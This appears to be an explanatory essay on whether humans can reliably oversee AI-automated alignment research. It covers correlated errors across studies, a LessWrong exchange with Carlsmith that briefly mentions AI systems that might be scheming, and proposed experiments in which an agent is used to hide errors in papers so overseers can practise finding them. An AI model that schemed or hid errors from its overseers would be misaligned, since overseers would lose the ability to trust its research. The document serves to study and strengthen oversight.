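Even reliable verdicts on individual studies may not lead to a reliable conclusion. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten would be wrong if a shared assumption were false, and that assumption has a one-in-ten chance of being false, the chance is at least one in ten. An overseer who checked each study separately could miss this shared risk.

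A reader replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research* on LessWrong argues that capabilities research can ultimately be judged by objective measures such as revenue, while alignment research depends on fallible human judgment. The reader concludes that alignment research may be harder to automate, however much effort people put into it.

Carlsmith replies that people can start by getting AI systems to do research as well as the best human experts, before they have to evaluate superhuman research. Those systems could then help with the next step. He expects the first step to be much easier, at least if the systems aren't scheming. He accepts that AI assistance may have limits. For example, a large team of untrained workers probably couldn't assess a new result in string theory, even if they divided up the work and listened to AI systems debate it.

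Bowkis and colleagues propose several oversight experiments, including a contest in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI help to find them. This would test whether overseers can draw the right conclusion from a whole body of evidence, which single tasks from MLE-bench or PaperBench can't test.

Lessons from scored tasks are most likely to apply to open-ended research when they concern ordinary errors. Data leakage, for example, works much the same way in a Kaggle competition and in an open-ended project, so an overseer who can find it in one should often be able to find it in the other. Success on scored tasks gives much less reason to expect that the overseer can judge whether a project was worth doing, because these tasks offer no practice at that judgment and no way to measure it.

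Completed research could provide a better test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects whose results came out after a model's training data ends. An experimenter could develop an oversight method on scored tasks, then apply it to the records of such a project at the points where the researchers had to choose what to do next. The experimenter would know how the project ended, and so could check an overseer's prediction that an experiment would fail. But if the overseer recommended a different project, the experimenter couldn't tell from the records whether it would have gone better.
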